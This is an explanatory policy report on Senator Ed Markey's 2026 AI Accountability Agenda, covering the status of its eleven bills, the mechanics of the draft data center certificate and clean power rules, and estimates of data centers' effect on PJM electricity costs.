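# Senator Ed Markey's AI Accountability Agenda: What the Bills Would Do

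## What did Senator Markey release in July 2026?

On July 10, 2026, Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, released *AI Accountability Agenda: Taking Power Back from Big Tech*, a policy document on artificial intelligence. It gathers eleven bills under six headings: workers, children, civil rights, health care, data centers and taxes. Markey had already introduced ten of them. The eleventh, a new bill released only as a draft, would require large data centers to obtain a federal certificate before construction.

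The agenda consists of eleven separate bills, and Congress will never vote on it as a whole. Biometric Update's *US lawmaker pushes AI safeguards for children and civil rights* reported that the agenda does not create a single legislative package. Stan (2026), in *Ed Markey's AI accountability bills take on Big Tech*, called it a package of bills, which is true in a loose sense but less accurate legally. Each bill takes its own route through Congress and can become law even if the other ten fail. One has passed the Senate, while most have no committee vote on record.

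Markey says he wants to address harm that AI is doing now. In the announcement from Senator Markey's office (2026), he complained that the conversation about AI had for too long been about "what's next", when Americans "need answers to what's happening right now". His examples were algorithms that decide who gets a home or a loan, data centers moving into neighborhoods, employers who use AI to watch their workers, and children who turn to a chatbot in a crisis and get coached toward harm. This focus on what his office calls "immediate harms" explains why the document includes a tax bill and a warehouse bill as well as a chatbot bill.

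The *AI Accountability Agenda* from Senator Markey's office sets out a "threat", a "human cost" and a "solution" under each heading. The human cost is usually one person's story. The workers heading describes a 63-year-old delivery driver and Army veteran whose company fired him by automated email in 2021, and who got more automated emails when he appealed. The tax heading instead describes types of people: a warehouse worker, a customer service representative and a family with a rising electricity bill.

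Markey also cites polls finding that half of Americans are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 57 percent of voters think its risks outweigh its benefits, 71 percent of Americans think it is advancing too quickly, and 18 percent of young people feel hopeful about it. He concludes that "Congress must regulate AI now". The polls are decent evidence of unease but weaker evidence for these particular bills, since none of the four figures measures support for any of them.

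Several of the bills would apply with or without AI. The Equal Tax Act concerns investment income from any source, the Warehouse Worker Protection Act concerns speed quotas, and COPPA 2.0, a children's privacy bill, covers online services in general.

### Markey and the agencies he would rely on

Markey has written technology law for decades. He served in the House of Representatives from 1976 until he moved to the Senate in 2013. As the senior Democrat on the House telecommunications subcommittee, he helped write the Telecommunications Act of 1996. That law, the first major overhaul of American communications law in about sixty years, opened telephone and cable markets to more competition and set up discounted internet connections for schools and libraries. In 1998, he sponsored the House version of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires online services to get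 a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. COPPA 2.0 would update that law.

In the Senate he belongs to the Commerce Committee, which handles most technology bills, and to the Environment and Public Works Committee.

Four federal agencies appear repeatedly below. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices and enforces the 1998 children's privacy law. Markey's chatbot and civil rights bills would leave much of the detail to the FTC. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates broadcasting, telephone, cable and satellite services. Under the data center draft, according to Stan, the FCC would also decide whether a data center may go ahead, which is very different from its usual work. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate electricity transmission, wholesale power sales and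 gas pipelines, while states mostly set the rates that households pay. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces federal air and water pollution laws.

### The eleven bills and where they stand

The bill stages below come mainly from a law firm and two private tracking services: Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), LegiScan's *No Robot Bosses Act* (2026) and its entries for the other worker bills, and FastDemocracy's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). The stage of the AI Environmental Impacts Act comes from the June announcement by Senator Markey's office (2026).

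| Heading | Bill | House partner | Introduced in the Senate | Last recorded stage | Source for the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | No Robot Bosses Act (S. 4833) | Suzanne Bonamici (H.R. 6371) | June 18, 2026 | In committee | LegiScan |
| Workers | Stop Spying Bosses Act (S. 4831) | Christopher Deluzio (H.R. 9402) | June 18, 2026 | In committee | LegiScan |
| Workers | Warehouse Worker Protection Act (S. 2613) | Donald Norcross (H.R. 4896) | July 31, 2025 | In committee | LegiScan |
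| Children | Youth AI Privacy Act (S. 4199) | None on Steptoe's list | March 25, 2026 | Through committee on August 5, 2026; no Senate floor vote on record | FastDemocracy |
| Children | COPPA 2.0 (S. 836) | House version is part of Brett Guthrie's H.R. 7757 | March 2025 | Passed both chambers, in different versions | Biometric Update |
| Civil rights | AI Civil Rights Act (S. 3308) | Yvette Clarke (H.R. 6356) | Second half of 2025 | Introduced | Steptoe |
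| Civil rights | Eliminating BIAS Act (number unconfirmed) | Summer Lee | Unconfirmed | Introduced | Biometric Update |
| Health care | Right to Override Act (S. 2997) | None on Steptoe's list | Second half of 2025 | Introduced | Steptoe |
| Data centers | AI Environmental Impacts Act (number unconfirmed) | Don Beyer | June 9, 2026 | Introduced | Senator Markey's office |
| Data centers | Protecting Communities from Data Center Impacts Act (no number) | None known | No sign of introduction | Discussion draft of July 13, 2026 | Senator Markey's office |
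| Taxes | Equal Tax Act (number unconfirmed) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Introduced | Senator Markey's office |

Steptoe does not say when the AI Civil Rights Act and the Right to Override Act were introduced. The Senate numbers its bills in order, and these two bills' numbers indicate that both were introduced between the end of July and the end of December 2025.

The bill stages given here may be out of date as of December 2026. Steptoe last updated its tracker on August 3, and the LegiScan and FastDemocracy entries run only to late August or early September, so none of them would show a committee vote in the autumn. On the children's bills, Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported on October 9 that the two chambers had still not agreed on online safety legislation.

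Some of the bills are much newer than others. Markey introduced three of them in the five weeks before he released the agenda, so part of it was clearly in preparation that spring. The House version of the No Robot Bosses Act dates from December 3, 2025, half a year before Markey's, according to LegiScan's *US HB6371* (2025). The U.S. Senate's *Warehouse Worker Protection Act* (2025) has two Republican cosponsors, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Roger Marshall of Kansas, and neither of the other worker bills has as many in the Senate.

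### From draft to law

Markey writes in the agenda that he has introduced legislation in each of the six areas. That is accurate, but for data centers he has introduced only the reporting bill, the AI Environmental Impacts Act. On July 10 he announced the certificate bill as a discussion draft, text that a legislator publishes for comment before formally introducing it. Senator Markey's office (2026) published the text on July 13, and Markey said he would work with communities, workers and others and learn from state and local measures.

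The *Protecting Communities from Data Center Impacts Discussion Draft* from Senator Markey's office is unfinished. Its first page has blanks for the date, the committee and the short title. There is no sign that Markey has introduced it since. Its provisions are best read as an opening position, and the wording could change a good deal before any committee sees it.

Any senator can introduce a bill without anyone's permission. The bill then receives a number and goes to the committee that covers its subject, which for the three worker bills was the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Because a bill has to pass both chambers, sponsors usually look for a House member to introduce the same or similar text there.

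Most bills never leave committee. The committee's chair decides which bills come up for a vote. In the 119th Congress, which began in January 2025, Republicans hold the majority in both chambers and chair the committees. A bill that comes up goes through a markup, a session in which members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber.

The Youth AI Privacy Act changed substantially in committee. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* lists a replacement text from Markey and amendments from Republican senators Ted Budd, Cynthia Lummis and Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee. The privacy group EPIC had endorsed the bill in March and welcomed the vote, but its *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) reported that the markup had weakened some provisions and removed others, including the private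 right of action, which would have let people sue over violations without waiting for the government. Because of these changes, the March text no longer accurately describes the bill.

Markey celebrated the result as unanimous in his office's *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Committee Passage of His Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). The committee recorded a voice vote, in which members answer aloud together and the clerk doesn't record names. The result still shows real support from both parties, but it doesn't commit any individual senator to a position on the Senate floor.

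The Senate can pass a bill quickly by unanimous consent. A senator asks that the bill pass, and it does unless someone objects. COPPA 2.0 passed the Senate this way in March 2026. Shortly before the October recess, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass the Kids Online Safety Act, a separate bill that would make social media platforms take care to prevent certain harms to minors. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked the request by objecting, Roll Call reported.

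The slow way needs sixty votes, because if some senators want to keep debating a bill, sixty of the hundred have to agree to move on. In November 2026 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a broad energy and infrastructure bill. One provision would make AI companies and data center developers pay for the power and grid upgrades their facilities need. *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (Greenwood, 2026) lists Markey among the 25 opponents, although his own draft would also make data centers pay for new grid infrastructure. The vote was on the whole bill, which would also speed up federal approval of energy projects, so it is weak evidence of his view on that provision.

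Markey's own bills would be hard to pass. Republicans hold 53 of the 100 Senate seats, so even with all 47 members of the Democratic caucus in favor, he would need 13 Republicans to reach 60 votes. Republicans also control the schedule. Tax legislation might avoid the 60-vote threshold through budget reconciliation, which lets Congress pass some tax and spending measures with a simple majority, but the majority party decides what goes into it.

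The House has its own committees and passes bills by simple majority. Both chambers must then approve identical wording, and COPPA 2.0 is stuck at this stage. The president can then sign or veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. President Trump has issued an executive order that seeks to limit state regulation of AI. Markey attacks that order in the agenda, writing that Congress should meet the states "in action" instead of stopping them.

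Any bill that has not become law when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and a member of the new Congress would have to reintroduce it under a new number. The data center bill is still a draft and has not been introduced. The Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate 91 to 3 in the previous Congress and still had to start again. Markey's AI Environmental Impacts Act also lapsed after he first introduced it in February 2024, and the version in the agenda is his second attempt.

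## How would the data center certificate and power rules work?

The discussion draft for large data centers has two parts. Title I covers the FCC certificate and money for pollution monitoring around data centers. Title II would have FERC write rules on how data centers connect to the grid and where their power comes from. A company planning a new grid-connected center would deal with both agencies, and neither approval would depend on the other.

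Both parts cover data centers that demand more than 50 megawatts, roughly the average use of 40,000 American homes. Facilities with one owner in one utility area count together, so a company could not escape the rules by splitting a 90-megawatt site into two 45-megawatt buildings. The FCC could add criteria to stop other kinds of evasion, but FERC would have no matching power in Title II. The definition isn't specific to AI, so a large cloud storage site would count too. It is unclear whether the 50 megawatts means peak demand, average demand or the amount in the utility contract, which matters for a center that opens small and grows.

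### What the FCC would decide

Under the text from Senator Markey's office, construction could not begin until the FCC certified that it "will not harm the public interest". The FCC would evaluate nine kinds of impact:

- air quality, including upstream and downstream emissions
- water quality, including temperature and toxic pollutants
- the availability and cost of water, both locally and across the watershed
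- average noise and light near the site
- energy costs and grid reliability, as FERC determines them
- the local ecosystem and wildlife
- the local economy, including public subsidies and tax exemptions
- community well-being, including community benefits agreements, in which a developer promises a neighborhood such things as money or jobs
- jobs, particularly full-time jobs that pay at least the local prevailing wage

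The FCC would have to consult the EPA, the Department of Energy, FERC, state utility commissions and regional grid operators. It would also have to consult local, state and tribal bodies, including zoning boards and consumer advocates. If it then found that the data center would not harm the public interest, it would have to issue the certificate.

The draft gives residents no formal role in the FCC's first decision. It requires public comment only in the later reviews, when the center may already be running. The FCC could invite comment on the first decision anyway, but it is odd that a bill about protecting communities does not require this.

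Every two years after issuing a certificate, the FCC would evaluate the center again on the same nine impacts. If the center no longer complied, the FCC could fine it in proportion to how long and how badly it had fallen short, or pursue other remedies. But the draft does not require the certificate to contain any conditions, so it isn't clear what a center would have to comply with. For example, if electricity prices in the region rose for several reasons after a center opened, the FCC would have to look at energy costs again, and the operator could not know beforehand whether it faced a fine. The draft also states no penalty for building without a certificate.

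Existing data centers would not need a certificate, however much water or power they use. The draft has no provision on expansions, but its requirement applies to construction "with respect to a data center", which could include a new hall at an existing site.

### The grants

The rest of Title I would authorize money for each fiscal year from 2027 through 2031.

| Purpose | Amount per year |
|---|---|
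| Air pollution monitoring and community response | $100 million |
| Water monitoring, pollution control and technical help | $130 million |
| Local noise programs | $20 million |
| Grants to partnerships between governments and community nonprofits | $560 million |
| Technical help for those partnerships | $40 million |
| Total | $850 million |

Two thirds of the money would go to the partnership grants. These would last up to three years and would have to benefit disadvantaged communities. A town and a local nonprofit could use one to measure pollution, train inspectors or help residents take part in zoning hearings. The EPA would also have two years to study how data center noise affects health and recommend ways to reduce it.

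The authorizations total $4.25 billion over five years, but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately, and it often appropriates less than it authorizes. The money would come from taxpayers because Title I has no fee on data centers to pay for the monitoring.

### Connecting to the grid

Title II would give FERC one year to issue its rules. Each transmission planning region, an area in which one body plans the high-voltage grid, would have to set up a separate interconnection queue for data centers. A company would pay one fee to join the queue and another if it left, and FERC would set the amount of each. Fees like these discourage speculative requests, which make it hard for planners to know how much demand is real.

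Companies in the queue would also have to pay the full cost of any new or upgraded infrastructure that serves the data center "directly or indirectly", including power plants and transmission lines. The word "indirectly" could cause a lot of argument over, for example, whether a company owes the whole cost of a new line or only a share if the line also relieves congestion for a nearby city.

Each company would sign a binding agreement to cut or shift its electricity use at peak times and whenever the grid is under stress. The utility or the regional grid body would make the request. The draft doesn't limit how often they could ask or how much the center must cut, and it sets no minimum notice.

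The labor rules require two kinds of agreement. A project labor agreement is a contract, made with at least two unions before hiring starts, that sets pay and conditions for a construction project. In a labor peace agreement, the employer promises to stay neutral if employees try to unionize and to recognize the union once a majority choose it. Senator Markey's office (2026) summarized these rules as high labor standards "for construction", but the definition of a labor peace agreement isn't limited to construction workers, so technicians who run the center could benefit too.

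Finally, no one could build a new "diesel storage facility" for a data center constructed after the law took effect. Markey's office says the aim is to avoid on-site diesel, which most large centers use in their backup generators. Read literally, the ban would cover fuel tanks but not backup generators, whether they burn diesel or natural gas.

### Where a 200-megawatt center would get its power

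The most demanding rule, on clean power, would require data centers that connect directly to high-voltage transmission lines to cover 100 percent of their peak demand with new renewable energy and storage, payments into a fund, or grid improvements. It would apply to centers that connect two years or more after enactment.

Companies could combine three approaches:

- **New supply in the region.** A company adds wind, solar, geothermal, hydropower or batteries to the grid in the same planning region. The supply has to be new and built for the data center.
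- **Supply on site.** This can cover at most 20 percent of demand.
- **The Distributed Renewable Energy Fund.** Payments have to cover at least 10 percent of demand. The Department of Energy would use the money to help low-income and disadvantaged communities get rooftop solar and similar equipment.

For a new center with a peak demand of 200 megawatts, at most 40 megawatts could come from on-site supply, and payments to the fund would have to cover at least 20. If the company built the maximum on site and paid the fund the minimum, it would need 140 megawatts from new supply elsewhere in the region. With the same payment but nothing built on site, it would need 180.

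An existing center would get more time to comply. It would have to meet the requirement for at least 40 percent of its peak demand by January 1, 2030, for at least 70 percent by January 1, 2035, and in full 20 years after enactment. In the table, the 20 percent cap and the 10 percent minimum apply to the center's whole demand at every step, which seems the most natural reading.

| 200-megawatt center | New center | Existing, 2030 | Existing, 2035 | Existing, 20 years after enactment |
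|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand that must comply | 200 MW | 80 MW | 140 MW | 200 MW |
| On site, at most | 40 MW | 40 MW | 40 MW | 40 MW |
| Through the fund, at least | 20 MW | 20 MW | 20 MW | 20 MW |
| New regional supply, with the most on site and the least through the fund | 140 MW | 20 MW | 80 MW | 140 MW |

On another reading, the minimum payment would be 10 percent of only the part that must comply, or 8 megawatts in 2030.

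A center counts as existing if it connects within two years of enactment. If the bill became law in January 2027, a center that connected in December 2028 would have until 2047 to comply fully, while one that connected two months later would have to comply at once. This would give developers a strong reason to rush to connect centers before the cutoff. The deadlines would also become unworkable if Congress took a few years to pass the bill. If it became law in mid-2029, FERC's rules would not be due until mid-2030, after the first deadline had passed.

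### What the brackets would change

Markey's staff left several choices in the draft in brackets, which usually means the wording is not settled. One is whether new regional supply would have to match the data center's electricity use "hour-by-hour" or "day-by-day," which could change the cost by hundreds of millions of dollars.

Suppose the 140 megawatts in the example run around the clock and the company uses only solar power. That takes 3,360 megawatt-hours a day. If solar panels average a quarter of their maximum output, the company needs 560 megawatts of panels. With daily matching, that's enough on an average day, because surplus power at noon offsets power from other sources at night. With hourly matching, the company also needs batteries for the night. If the panels cover 10 hours, the batteries have to supply 140 megawatts for the other 14, or 1,960 megawatt-hours. At an illustrative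 $250,000 per megawatt-hour, the batteries would cost about $490 million, on top of about $670 million for panels at $1.2 million per megawatt. A mix with wind power would need fewer batteries, but hourly matching would still cost more than daily matching.

Daily matching also has an environmental drawback, because a center could comply with the rule and still run every night on power from gas plants.

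The draft also leaves in brackets whether the on-site cap and the fund minimum apply to peak demand or to total energy demand. Under the peak version, a center that peaks at 200 megawatts but averages 150 could put 40 megawatts on site. If that means 40 megawatts of solar panels, they would produce about 10 megawatts on average. Under the energy version, on-site power could supply a fifth of the center's yearly use, an average of 30 megawatts, which would take about 120 megawatts of panels.

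The size of payments to the fund is just as uncertain. A company would pay the "monetary value" of the megawatts, which could mean the price of capacity (a promise to have power available at peak times) or the price of electricity. For 20 megawatts, it would pay $2.2 million a year at an illustrative capacity price of $300 per megawatt per day, or $8.8 million at an illustrative electricity price of $50 per megawatt-hour. The payment also has no upper limit, so a company could apparently cover almost all of its demand this way and build very little, even if the rooftop panels the fund paid for produced far less than the center used.

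Some of the remaining problems are probably drafting mistakes. The section on the fund refers to payments under "paragraph (2)(C)", which does not exist. One paragraph counts grid improvements, such as better conductors or equipment that redirects power onto less crowded lines, toward the 100 percent, but another omits them from the list of ways to comply. The bill lists batteries as a renewable source without restricting what charges them, so a battery charged with gas-fired power might count.

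Leaving out nuclear power looks deliberate, and questionable if the aim is clean power at all hours, because reactors run day and night and emit no carbon dioxide in operation. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the output of a reactor that its owner plans to restart at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A deal like that would not count toward the 100 percent. Supporters of the exclusion could answer that new reactors take many years to build and that nuclear waste also burdens communities.

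A larger gap is that Title II covers only companies in the queue and centers connected to the transmission system. A company that built its own gas plant and stayed off the grid would still need an FCC certificate, but would avoid the fees, the labor agreements and the clean power rule. Stricter grid rules would make this option more attractive, and the neighbors of such a center would live next to a gas plant as well as a data center.

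### Does the certificate set minimum standards?

Markey writes in the agenda that the certificate would affirm that a center has met "minimum standards" for energy, environmental and economic impacts. Senator Markey's office (2026) repeated this when it announced the agenda. But the certificate section sets no such standards. It doesn't limit water use, noise or emissions, and it gives no guidance on whether, for example, 50 permanent jobs can make up for a strained aquifer. The radius for measuring noise and light is left blank, as "[X] miles".

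Fixed national limits might work badly, because the same amount of water matters more in Arizona than in Michigan. Congress has also given the FCC "public interest" standards before, and the Supreme Court upheld one for broadcasting in 1943. But a flexible test is not a minimum standard. Title II comes closer to a minimum standard because it requires 100 percent clean power, but the FCC would not have to check compliance with Title II before issuing a certificate.

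The certificate rule's effect would depend on how the FCC interpreted "will not harm". Almost any large building harms someone a little, so the FCC could refuse nearly every application if any harm were enough to refuse a certificate. But if benefits could outweigh harms, as the inclusion of jobs and the local economy suggests, it could approve nearly all of them. The president nominates the commissioners, so the interpretation could change after an election.

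### Why a communications regulator?

Neither the draft nor the agenda gives a reason for choosing the FCC. The agenda's data center section refers only to "the federal government".

Markey may have chosen the FCC because he treats AI as a continuation of his work on communications law. In a speech on December 1, he said Congress faced the same question with AI as it had with broadband (Saxena, 2026, *Author of the 1996 Telecom Act, Sen. Markey Now Has a 6-Part*). He also sits on the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees the FCC and questioned its leaders in December 2025 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Oversight of the Federal Communications Commission*). A bill that gives the FCC new powers has a good chance of going to that committee, where he would have a vote on it.

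Data centers also have a connection to communications. They depend on fiber networks to move data in and out, as Ramzanali (2026) told the Commerce Committee in July in *Written Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*. The FCC has a precedent for approving construction, since the Communications Act of 1934 required telephone companies to get a certificate before building new lines.

Still, the FCC would have to rely on other agencies to assess effects on air, water, wildlife and electricity prices. The draft already has FERC determine the effects on energy costs. The EPA or FERC would need less outside help, although neither covers all of these areas.

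### The comparison with gas pipelines

FERC already runs a comparable system. Under the Natural Gas Act, a company needs a certificate of "public convenience and necessity" from FERC before it builds an interstate gas pipeline. To issue one, FERC must find that the public needs the pipeline. Under its 1999 policy statement, FERC first asks whether the project is financially viable without subsidies from existing customers, then weighs the public benefits against the harm to those customers, competing pipelines, landowners and communities. It often attaches conditions to the certificate.

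Markey's test is easier in one respect, because a data center company would not have to show that anyone needs the center. But a pipeline company's certificate lets it take private land by eminent domain, with compensation, and usually overrides state and local siting rules. The data center certificate would add a federal veto while leaving state and local rules in place and giving the company no new rights. Markey's office says the certificate would come before permitting, but the draft only requires it before construction, so a company might spend years on local permits and then be refused a certificate by the FCC.

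A federal certificate would probably also trigger a review under the National Environmental Policy Act, which applies to major federal decisions. Many data centers on private land avoid one now because they need no major federal approval. A 2023 amendment to the law generally gives agencies two years to finish a full environmental impact statement and one year to finish a shorter assessment. In a 2025 case about a Utah railway, the Supreme Court allowed agencies to leave the effects of separate upstream and downstream projects out of these reviews, but Markey's draft would require the FCC to consider upstream and downstream emissions.

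### Could FERC write these rules?

FERC is already working on some of the issues in Title II. On June 18, 2026, it ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting "large loads", meaning very large electricity users such as data centers. In its order to PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or parts of 13 states and the District of Columbia, FERC (2026) described "a host of urgent challenges" in serving large loads while keeping power reliable and affordable. FERC also raised the idea of a standard agreement under which large loads would bear the cost and risk of the transmission upgrades they need, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026). Markey's draft treats transmission costs similarly but also includes the cost of power plants.

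The limits of FERC's authority are a bigger problem for Markey. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026) explains that FERC claimed exclusive authority over interstate transmission service for large loads, including the studies that determine which upgrades they need. FERC left states in charge of the terms of retail sales, who may sell power to these customers, and the siting and construction of the projects. States have historically also regulated how retail customers connect to the grid, a power FERC had never claimed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*.

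The separate queue and the transmission payments therefore fit fairly well with what FERC does now, but rules about unions, new power plants and a company's choice of energy source fit badly. An October decision shows how tight the limits on FERC's authority are. FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for large loads, including rules for them to bring new generating capacity, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). It found that PJM's plan to cut power to large loads that lacked matching new generation intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory. Markey's draft contains provisions similar to both the capacity rules and the power cuts.

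Congress can give FERC new powers, and a direct order to write these rules would probably do so. But the draft does not amend the part of the Federal Power Act that divides authority between FERC and the states. It only states, in a nonbinding "sense of Congress" section, that heavy electricity use by data centers "constitutes interstate commerce". The rules' reach in Texas is also uncertain, because most of the state has its own grid, largely outside FERC's control. States would probably sue, and clearer wording would help FERC win.

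The draft would also require state regulators to consider similar requirements for the utilities they oversee, though they could decide against them. They would have to start within 180 days and finish within a year. States that have already considered comparable rules would not have to do so again. Since FERC would have a year to write its own rules, some states might have to decide before seeing the federal version.

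### Delay, cost and China

The technology and energy industries have made their case mainly in the wider dispute over FERC's rules, where the demand is for what Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) calls "speed to power". Energy Secretary Chris Wright urged FERC to act so that the United States could compete better with China, AP reported. According to McGuireWoods, FERC has repeatedly said that how the transmission system works is critical to winning the AI race.

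Markey's certificate process has no deadline, so an application could sit at the FCC for years without approval or refusal. FERC chose orders to individual grid operators over a national rule partly because it expected faster results and less risk of delay from lawsuits, according to the National Law Review. Larry Gasteiger, a former FERC official who now runs the transmission group WIRES, also pointed to the "time lags" of a long rulemaking in Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders*. Title II would require national rules within a year, which might overtake work already in progress. On November 16, PJM proposed studying requests from large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review, Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. A separate data center queue would be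 hard to combine with that review.

Markey's reply in the agenda is that Americans face a "false choice" between technological progress and basic protections. A more practical reply is that projects already face delays because communities don't want them. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, said that more than 100 communities in 12 states had passed moratoriums on data centers, The Washington Times (2026) reported. A trusted federal review might calm some of that opposition, but it could not lift the moratoriums, so a company might wait for the FCC and still be unable to build. FERC's alternative isn't purely voluntary. FERC will dictate the solutions if grid operators fail to fix the problems, its commissioner David LaCerte said, according to *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

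Markey has the better argument on cost, at least for grid upgrades. Someone has to pay for a new line, and if the data center doesn't, other ratepayers will. The principle has support in both parties. President Trump's national framework includes protecting ratepayers from the cost of extra power demand. The House has also passed a Republican-led bill with a similar aim, but a Democrat blocked it in the Senate for not going far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans from data center energy*. There is less agreement on clean power. Chow (2026) reported in *Congress’s Permitting Bill Is a ‘Massive Giveaway’ to the AI Data Center* that environmentalists say a bipartisan permitting bill would make gas-powered data centers easier to build.

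The cost objection is strongest against the clean power rule. In the example above, panels and batteries for hourly matching came to more than $1 billion. An AI data center of that size costs several billion dollars, including its chips, by common industry estimates. The company would save on electricity bills for decades, but it would need much more money at the start, as well as a sunny site with a grid connection for 560 megawatts of panels.

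The China argument is mostly about delay. A company that can afford billions of dollars' worth of chips can probably afford its share of a transmission line. A two-year wait for a certificate would be a bigger problem, because AI models go out of date in months. Markey could answer much of this objection by adding a deadline for the FCC and published limits, so that a company knows in advance whether its site would pass. Neither change would weaken the protection for neighbors, and published limits would give them something definite to enforce.

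## What do data centers cost the people who live near them?

Markey argues that his data center bills are needed because neighbors and other ratepayers are paying for the AI industry's growth. The evidence on electricity bills is fairly strong, although both figures he uses need qualifying. There is much less evidence on water, air pollution and noise, because the harm is local and nobody collects comparable measurements nationwide.

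### How a data center can raise other people's bills

Most of the evidence on electricity bills comes from PJM's capacity auctions, in which PJM pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. PJM forecasts the peak, accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough capacity, and pays every accepted plant the same price, usually that of the most expensive offer it accepted. Utilities pass the cost on to their customers.

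Suppose a region needs 10,000 megawatts of capacity, and the most expensive plant accepted charges $50 per megawatt per day. That price applies to all 10,000 megawatts, so customers pay $500,000 a day. New data centers then add 500 megawatts of demand, and the only plants left charge $150. All 10,500 megawatts are now priced at $150, so the data centers pay $75,000 a day and the original customers pay $1.5 million, three times as much as before for the same capacity.

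Transmission costs are shared differently. PJM divides the cost of its largest new lines among utilities, half by each area's share of peak demand and half by an analysis of which areas use the line. Customers in one state can therefore pay for lines needed for another state's data centers. Maryland's Office of People's Counsel, which represents the state's utility customers, complained to FERC about this in May and estimated the extra cost to Maryland homeowners at $1.6 billion over ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Push to Add $1.6 Billion to Maryland Power Bills, State Says* (2026). That is roughly $6 a month per household.

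The local utility then divides its own costs among households, businesses and large users, under rules that state regulators approve. If a utility builds a substation for a data center that costs $10 million a year, and divides the cost by peak demand, a data center with 10 percent of the peak pays $1 million and other customers pay $9 million. If the company cancels the project, the other customers may pay the full cost. For this reason, some states now require data centers to sign long contracts with minimum payments.

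But a data center can also lower other customers' bills. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year and 1,000 megawatts of demand, or $100,000 per megawatt. A new 200-megawatt data center requires equipment costing $10 million a year. The cost per megawatt falls to about $92,000, because the fixed costs are spread over more demand. If the equipment costs $40 million a year instead, the cost per megawatt rises to about $117,000. In this example, other customers gain as long as the new equipment costs less than $20 million a year.

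Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found in 2025 that states where electricity demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, the legislature's audit commission found in 2024 that data centers were paying their full share of costs at the time, but warned that further growth would probably raise everyone's bills. Neither study covers the period since June 2025, when PJM's higher capacity prices reached customers.

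### Where does the $9.3 billion come from?

Markey writes in the agenda that data centers added an estimated $9.3 billion to ratepayers' costs in the PJM region in 2025. He cites Kunkel's *Projected data center growth spurs PJM capacity prices by factor of 10* (2025), an article for a think tank that favors renewable energy. Kunkel took the figure from Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor.

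The monitor reran PJM's July 2024 auction without existing and forecast demand from data centers, and total payments to power plants were $9.3 billion lower. RTO Insider reported that the actual total was $14.7 billion, so data centers accounted for 63 percent of it. Kunkel gives the correct dollar figure but mistakenly describes the 63 percent as a share of the increase in prices.

However, the year given for the $9.3 billion is wrong. The auction covered June 2025 through May 2026, so only seven of its twelve months fell in 2025. If the $9.3 billion is spread evenly over those twelve months, about $5.4 billion falls in 2025. PJM's total capacity costs rose from $2.8 billion in 2024 to $10.6 billion in 2025, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). If data centers had added $9.3 billion of the 2025 total, the remaining $1.3 billion would be less than half of the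 total for 2024.

"Ratepayers" includes the data centers themselves, which made up about 7,900 megawatts of demand in that auction, or roughly 5 percent of PJM's peak. If they paid 5 percent of the total, the extra cost to everyone else was about $8.6 billion over the twelve months. Some customers avoided part of that cost because their utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts, a point PJM made about its latest auction, according to Power Magazine.

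Rerunning an auction with the offers that power plants actually made is a good way to find out how much the price depended on data centers. PJM (2024) did not dispute the results of the monitor's earlier simulations of the same auction, though it objected to other things. But the method can't show what PJM would look like if nobody had built the data centers. With less demand, owners might have closed more old plants, which would have pushed the price back up. The monitor also warned that its results were not forecasts of the next auction, according to the American Public Power Association.

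The method also doesn't rule out other causes. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission lists data centers as one reason for higher prices, along with the closing of old power plants and the slow opening of new ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis argues that PJM underestimates the capacity of its existing power plants by about 4 gigawatts, which wasted about $12 billion of ratepayers' money from 2025 to 2027. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Don’t Blame Data Centers for PJM’s Failures* blames PJM's rules and power companies that profit from scarcity.

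These explanations are compatible with the monitor's. When supply barely covers demand, either less demand or more supply would sharply lower the price, so both estimates can be right. Adding them together would count some of the same dollars twice. It is fair to say that data centers added billions of dollars, but not that they were the only cause.

### What newer estimates show

The monitor has since made the same calculation for three more auctions. The prices below come from Kunkel and from the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). Most of the cost estimates come from the monitor's figures in Utility Dive. The 2026/27 estimate comes from subtracting the other years from the monitor's totals.

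| Year of supply, from June | Price per megawatt per day | Extra cost from data centers | Share of all payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | No estimate | No estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $6.5 billion | 40% |
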